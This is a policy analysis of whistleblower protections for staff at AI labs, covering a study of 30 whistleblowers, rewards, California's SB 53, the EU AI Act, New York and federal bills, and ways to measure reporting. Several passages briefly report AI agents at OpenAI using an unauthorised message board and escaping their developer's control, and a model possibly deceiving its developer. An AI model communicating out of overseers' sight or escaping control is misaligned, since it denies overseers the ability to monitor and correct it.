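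### Thirty whistleblowers

Beri and Baker wanted to help governments design an office that would receive tips about the AI industry and offer rewards and protection. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, but not AI. They spent one and a half to three hours studying each case, using news reports, interviews and other sources.

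At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they exposed. The sources didn't always settle a question, so many results are ranges:

| What happened or what they feared | Share of the 30 |
|---|---|
| They suffered retaliation | 57–67% |
| Their career suffered | 43–57% |
| Their career benefited | 17–30% |
| Fear of retaliation had discouraged them | 43–83% |
| Social pressure had discouraged them | 47–77% |
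| Doubt that anyone would act had discouraged them | 40–83% |

The last three rows resemble the reasons people stay silent in ordinary workplaces. A law against firing whistleblowers does little about an employee's fear of losing her friends, and nothing about her doubt that the regulator will read her report.

The sample can't show which measures make people speak, because everyone in it spoke and eventually succeeded. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and tried to compensate by noting what they could find about colleagues who had stayed silent. They also accept that famous cases are unusual. Only 13% of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, but that figure could be too low because anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous. The retaliation figure could be too high, because a whistleblower who is punished makes a better news story than one who is thanked.

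Their recommendations include rewards, anonymous reporting, enough staff to handle tips, and an adviser to help people judge whether they have seen a violation. These are sensible responses to the fears in the table, but the 30 cases do not test any of these recommendations.

### Three objections to rewards

#### False reports

Paying for tips could attract people who exaggerate or lie. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received about 24,980 tips and complaints and gave awards to 47 people, or about one person for every 530 tips. That ratio doesn't show how many tips were false. The two figures cover different cases, because an award can come years after the tip, and many tips that didn't lead to awards will have been honest but too vague, too minor or about something lawful.

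Beri and Baker argue that false tips matter only if they succeed. Companies have less reason to obey the law if a regulator often fines innocent ones. A liar has little to gain from a programme that pays only after it has proved a violation. But someone still has to read all the tips. Critics put the SEC's team at 30 to 50 people, which would mean at least 500 tips a year for each of them. A true warning could easily be missed or read too late to matter. The evidence therefore supports the objection more on cost and delay than on wrongful punishment.

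#### Bypassing the employer

An employee who hopes for a large payment might go straight to the regulator, or wait for the wrongdoing, and therefore the fine, to grow. In the 30 cases, half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% eventually told an outsider. This suggests many people go outside only after their employer has failed to respond. But only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them, so the sample provides little evidence of what people do when millions of dollars are at stake.

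Paying the same reward to people who tell their employer first and the regulator soon afterwards could reduce the risk that rewards lead staff to skip internal reporting. Going straight to a regulator loses little when the suspected person runs the department or the company has ignored earlier warnings, because an internal report would mainly give the company time to prepare a defence.

#### Crowding out conscience

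People who would have spoken on principle might feel that a reward makes the act less honourable, or fear that others will think they did it for the money. Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, at least 87% seemed to have a moral motive and at least 27% a financial one. Money might have been the sole motive in only one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's fraud.

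People offered large rewards can still have moral motives. Beri and Baker cite a 2010 study of people who had exposed pharmaceutical companies through lawsuits that could pay them a share of the proceeds. The three main motives these whistleblowers gave were integrity, justice and altruism, although people have an obvious reason to describe themselves that way. Wallmeier's review found that experiments conflict on whether rewards crowd out moral motives. In the health care figures, employees revealed a much larger share of frauds where rewards were likely, a rough indication that rewards attracted more people than they put off.

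### Which measures have the best evidence?

The table ranks the measures by how well the evidence shows that they bring out information that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

| Measure | Best-supported effect | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limits on NDAs in employment contracts | More negative reviews and news that anyone can read | Three states, and laws that also banned retaliation |
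| 2. Publicity about enforcement | About 15% more tips to the safety regulator | One study, in one field |
| 3. Rewards | Employees reveal more frauds in health care | Few cases, and industries that differ in other ways |
| 4. Bans on retaliation | Fewer workplace injuries | Little sign that more people speak |
| 5. Limits on secret settlements | Little disruption to the courts | No measure of what the public learned |

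The study of press releases has the cleanest design, because whether a case falls just above or just below a cutoff is close to random. Limits on NDAs still rank first because different researchers found effects in reviews, news coverage and inspections, and because reviews and news reach outsiders directly. The order of rewards and bans on retaliation is less certain. If the aim were to prevent injuries rather than to inform outsiders, bans on retaliation would rank above rewards, because none of these studies measured the effect of rewards on physical harm.

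The measures may also depend on one another, so a government that adopts only one should probably expect a smaller effect than the studies found.

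## Which of these measures exist for AI labs, and how could their effect be measured?

As of December 2026, California and the European Union forbid retaliation against certain people who report dangers or breaches of AI law. Both have officials who receive such reports, but neither pays a reward for them.

### California

California's SB 53, the AI law whose late amendments narrowed its protection, has been in force since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the full text. The law's main protection is for "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities but not a recruiter. An engineer who notices something odd while training models could have trouble proving that the law covers her.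 The definition mentions only employees, so contractors seem to have no protection under it.

Covered employees can report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. But the danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

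They can also report breaches of SB 53's rules for developers. These rules forbid large developers from ignoring their own published safety frameworks or making materially false statements about following them, which means that many broken promises are now illegal. Employees who don't work on safety can report these violations too, under the older section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, but neither provision protects those employees if they report a danger that doesn't involve a violation of the law.

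Suppose a covered employee at OpenAI had reported the unauthorised message board a team saw in late May. The agents were escaping their developer's control, a type of incident SB 53 lists. But nobody had been hurt, and the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe the problem could lead to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars of damage. A court might accept that after the attack on Hugging Face, but it would have been much harder to argue in May.

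California's SB 53 protects employees' reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers, and covered colleagues with authority to investigate. It does not protect disclosures to journalists or outside evaluators. Reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't use that law to obtain them.

An employee who sues under SB 53 has to show only that reporting contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have punished the employee anyway. A judge can block a dismissal while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten colleagues into silence. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees. The law's fines of up to $1 million apply to failures such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident, but not to retaliation.

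### The European Union

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive bans retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law, and Article 87 of the *EU AI Act* applies the directive to breaches of that Act. Article 87 took effect on 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that when lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk systems in July, they kept this date.

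The directive covers more people than SB 53. Koivula and Koch list employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers, who can report inside the organisation, to the authorities or, in certain circumstances, to the public. The directive doesn't cover dangers that involve no breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger can itself be a breach.

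The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on these models, opened a reporting channel in November 2025. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* says that people with a professional connection to a developer can report anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds that three staff members receive all the reports and promise to confirm receipt within seven days and give an update on the investigation within three months, or six at most. AIWI advised on the channel's policies and says it cannot verify that the protections work in practice.

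An engineer in San Francisco can also use the channel, but EU law would not protect her from her American employer, so she would have to rely on anonymity. The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so for the channel's first eight months it had little power to punish violations reported there.

### New York and Congress

New York's legislature considered strong protection for AI staff but dropped it in 2026. The original RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models, had a section protecting employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Companies could have had to pay up to $10,000 per violation for each employee they punished, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*.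 The law firm Davis Polk lists the section's absence among the main differences from California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

Staff in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law, which covers serious dangers to the public even when the conduct causing them is legal, and has no 50-casualty threshold. In that respect, they are better protected than staff in California.

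Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Sayidali and colleagues report that in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried a faster route by proposing nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A separate draft from that month, Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), combines whistleblower protection with independent audits of labs.

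Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report to managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress. It would cover reports of violations of federal law and of substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. People who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back, twice their lost pay, and compensation. They could not sign these rights away in a contract.

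*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) supports the bill of that name but identifies a serious weakness in its wording. A warning about a danger that breaks no law is protected only if the company failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. No other federal whistleblower law has this condition, and the bill doesn't define an appropriate response. A lab could hold one meeting about a warning, fire the person who gave it, and then argue that the warning wasn't protected because the lab had responded. The bill also leaves out researchers at outside evaluation groups such as METR, who don't work for the lab but may see that it has reported its test results selectively.

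| Law | Who it protects | Does it cover lawful dangers? | Who can receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | Yes, if catastrophic | Attorney general, federal authorities, some people in the company |
| California, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | No | Government, some people in the company |
| EU directive and AI Act | Employees, former staff, contractors, suppliers, job applicants | No, but the Act makes ignoring some dangers illegal | The company, authorities, sometimes the public |
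| New York, general law | Workers generally | Yes | A supervisor or public body |
| Federal bill (proposed) | Current and former employees, contractors | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | The company, regulators, law enforcement, Congress |

### What the labs promise their own staff

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to have an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously, and to send each person who reports a monthly update on the investigation. Directors and senior officers must see the reports and the company's responses every quarter, except where a report accuses one of them. The company must tell covered employees about their rights every year or display a notice at work, but it does not have to publish its procedures.

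In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI had not, though some may have done so since.

OpenAI published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. The policy forbids retaliation and offers the anonymous hotline that the company had mentioned in its reply to the Right to Warn letter. Anthropic's channel, described in its Responsible Scaling Policy, is for breaches of that policy, so an employee who thinks the company is following a bad policy may have nothing to report through it. Both companies receive and investigate the reports themselves, and neither promises to publish how many it receives or what it does about them. Outsiders can therefore compare the companies' promises but not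 how well they keep them.

### Ways to learn what staff know without waiting for a volunteer

All these channels depend on someone deciding to speak. An outsider with enough access can instead ask staff directly, so that answering doesn't mark anyone as a troublemaker.

#### Interviews by outside reviewers

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how an outside firm could check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to such reviews. Reviewers might read documents, inspect systems and interview staff. The paper cites earlier research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not shared with senior managers.

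According to the paper, some employees are also likely to censor themselves. Fear of retaliation and a belief that speaking up is futile could keep them quiet with a reviewer as well as with their boss. Staff whose wealth depends on a successful release have a shared reason to play down problems, and the paper cites an experiment in which groups behaved less honestly when they earned rewards together. Some may also worry that answering would breach an NDA. The company also has a reason to be cautious, because a written record that it knew of a danger and did nothing could help someone sue it for negligence.

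Homewood and colleagues suggest anonymous surveys, private interviews, protection for people who report concerns, and a clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements allow. These measures are sensible, but the researchers have not tested them in AI labs. Reviewers could also interview everyone on a few randomly chosen teams, so that managers could not identify a source from the list of people interviewed. A detail known to only two people could still identify the source, so where possible reviewers should instead cite a document that confirms it.

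The choice of reviewer also matters. Homewood and colleagues rate the four largest accounting firms highly for handling sensitive information and checking compliance, but low for knowledge of AI. They rate evaluation groups such as METR roughly the opposite way, and suggest combining the two kinds of reviewer. Law firms are skilled interviewers, and legal privilege can protect what staff tell them, but a company could also use it to keep embarrassing answers from the public. Any reviewer the lab chooses and pays has a reason to avoid offending it.

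Outsiders also need to learn what a review found. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the reviewer looks only at material such as published policies and organisation charts, and the lab announces only that a review took place. That would reveal nothing about what staff know. In the most demanding version, the reviewer draws on interviews and technical records, and the lab publishes a summary.

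#### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei called for laws that would place evaluators inside frontier labs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have the government place the evaluators, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Evaluators who work at a lab every day could read test records as they appear and hear about disputes that never reach a report. They would probably have learned of the message boards at OpenAI sooner than METR's investigators, who arrived after the attack. But after years of sharing an office with a team, evaluators may come to like its members and see problems their way. They would also owe their employer confidentiality. If the law lets them report only to a government office, that office might not act on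 their warnings, as happened with the air traffic controllers' warnings near Reagan National Airport.

#### Testimony under legal compulsion

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. The agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

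A company can't easily accuse an employee of disloyalty for obeying a legal order to give evidence. An NDA doesn't normally excuse her from complying, and she risks prosecution if she lies. The hospital inquiries obtained much of their evidence through such orders.

However, investigators have to know whom to ask and what to ask about. Executives may be the wrong witnesses because they may not know what their staff have found, as with OpenAI's message boards. Witnesses also prepare with lawyers and tend to answer only what they are asked. The Commission has to connect its questions to unfair or deceptive business practices, and it may keep the answers confidential for years.

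### Which effects should carry over?

Nobody has measured the effect of any of these measures at an AI lab, so the best available evidence comes from hospitals, aviation and business. Labs differ from those workplaces in ways that should make some of the effects smaller.

The clearest results came from limits on NDAs, after which workers wrote harsher reviews and the press published more about companies' misconduct. Such limits should also lead employees of AI labs to disclose more, since fear of a lawsuit doesn't depend on the industry. The effect may be smaller at labs, though, because news coverage rose mainly for large companies, where leakers are probably harder to identify. If only five people at a lab know about a project, a manager guessing at random has a one in five chance of identifying the leaker. Glassdoor reviews also mostly described pay, managers and colleagues, which everyone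 at a company can see, whereas few employees see a failed safety test.

If rewards worked in health care, it was because the government could recover huge sums. At a lab, they would have to outweigh the equity an employee could lose. If California paid whistleblowers 10 to 30% of a fine, as the American financial regulator does, SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million would produce a reward of $100,000 to $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity. A reward that small might persuade someone already inclined to speak, but it would not make up for such a loss.

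Equity also weakens protection against retaliation. An engineer who earns $400,000 a year might lose $3 million in unvested shares if a lab illegally dismissed her. If she were then out of work for a year, the federal bill would give her $800,000, twice her lost salary. Gitau and colleagues point out that courts have not settled whether unvested equity counts as a loss, and they want the law to say that it does. They also want the law to forbid threats to a worker's visa, which are probably more common in AI labs than in the average American factory.

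Tips about AI risk can also be harder to verify. An inspector who gets a tip about an unguarded machine can visit and see whether the guard is missing, but an official who hears that a model may be deceiving its developer might need months of expert work to find out, and might never be sure. Tips to the workplace safety regulator led to fewer injuries because inspectors could act on them. If AI regulators can't act on the tips they get, staff will notice, and more of them could stay silent because reporting seems futile than because they are afraid.

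Aviation may be the most useful precedent for labs. Pilots began to report in large numbers once reports went to an independent body, NASA, and honest mistakes went unpunished. Lab staff have much the same reason to distrust their employer's hotline. But while NASA can hide a pilot among many thousands by removing a name and a flight number, a lab report may still be easy to trace without such details. An AI scheme would probably have to pool reports from several labs and publish patterns rather than individual cases.

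Training and speak-up guardians have the weakest case. Researchers have found little evidence that either prevents harm in hospitals, and training employees to speak up doesn't make it harder for a lab's managers to ignore them.

### How to find out

A test of these measures should show separately whether staff notice problems, tell someone, get a response and suffer for speaking up. No single number can show all four, so researchers would need several kinds of data.

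Every six months, an outside body could ask all of a lab's staff whether they had seen a safety problem, whether they told anyone, whether any action followed, and whether people outside the company found out. Suppose 100 people say they saw a problem, 60 of them reported it, 25 saw some action, and 3 know that people outside the company found out. Then 40 people stayed silent and 35 reported a problem but saw no action, and the lab would need different remedies for each group. Several people may describe the same problem, so these are counts of witnesses rather than of problems. The survey would also miss problems that nobody noticed and staff who had resigned.

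Staff who doubt that a survey is anonymous can still answer honestly if it uses a technique called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering "Have you kept quiet about a serious safety problem?" Those who get heads say yes whatever the truth, and those who get tails answer honestly, so nobody can tell whether a particular yes is an admission. If 120 of 200 people say yes, about 100 did so because of the coin. The other 20 or so came from the roughly 100 people who answered honestly, which suggests that about 20% of those surveyed have kept quiet.

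This survey method gives a less precise estimate, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for a direct question that everyone answered truthfully. At a lab with a few hundred staff, the survey could detect widespread silence but not a modest improvement.

Nobody has published figures of this kind for frontier labs. AIWI has not released the numbers from its 2025 survey, and the results of its new survey are not out yet.

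Labs and regulators could also publish how many reports they receive, how long they take to act, and what they do. SB 53 will provide a little of this information. From 1 January 2027, California's attorney general must send the governor and the legislature a yearly summary with anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed. The summary need not say how quickly anyone acted, and it will not include reports that stay inside a company.

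Such counts will be hard to interpret. A rise could mean more problems or more trust, as with the NHS guardians, and small counts vary by chance. A lab that averages about five serious reports a year will get eight or more in roughly one year out of seven, even if nothing has changed. Time to action is more informative, provided the company closes a case only when it fixes the fault or records why there was none, not when it sends a reply.

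To measure retaliation, an independent body could follow people who reported a concern for two years and compare their pay, promotions and departures with those of similar colleagues. At a lab, the comparison should also include access to any share sales that the company controls. Suppose 5 of 20 people who reported a concern leave within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues. Chance alone would produce at least five departures about 4% of the time. But some of the five may have left because they were worried about the company, not because it punished them. This method would also miss people who reported anonymously and those who kept quiet because they expected punishment. No lab is known to publish such a comparison.

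Test reports would show whether a channel works. Eugene Soltes found broken phone lines and wrong addresses by sending invented inquiries to company hotlines, and an outside body could do the same to labs with their boards' consent. It could also plant harmless faults, such as a safety test with an obviously impossible result, and count how many of them staff report. Researchers would know the total number of planted faults, which they don't know for real problems, so they could calculate the reporting rate directly. If staff report 6 of 20 planted faults, the rate is 30%, though with so few faults the true rate could be from about 15% to 52%.

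Reporting a strange test result takes far less courage than accusing a director of misleading the public, so a test using planted faults would probably overestimate how often staff report the most sensitive problems. Too many fake reports could also make investigators slower to believe real ones. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind at an AI lab.

Finally, researchers could compare groups that gain legal protection at different times, as they did with state limits on NDAs. SB 53 allows an unusual comparison within a single company because it covers only some employees. Suppose the share of covered employees who have kept quiet about a danger falls from 40% to 28% after the law, while the share among their uncovered colleagues falls from 42% to 38%. The first share fell by 12 percentage points and the second by 4, so the law's estimated effect is a reduction of 8 percentage points.

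The comparison has several weaknesses. Employees may not know which group they belong to. The Hugging Face attack happened seven months after SB 53 took effect, and it may have changed safety teams more than others. With only a handful of frontier labs, one unusual company could determine the result. Comparing California with Europe would be harder still, because they differ in much besides their whistleblower laws.

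The biggest obstacle is that researchers need survey answers from before a law takes effect. It is already too late to collect them for SB 53 and the EU's protection, unless AIWI's unpublished 2025 figures can serve as a baseline. If Congress passes the federal bill, it will newly protect many contractors and non-safety staff in California, where safety staff already have some protection. Researchers could then make another comparison inside the same labs, but only if somebody surveys both groups before the bill takes effect.
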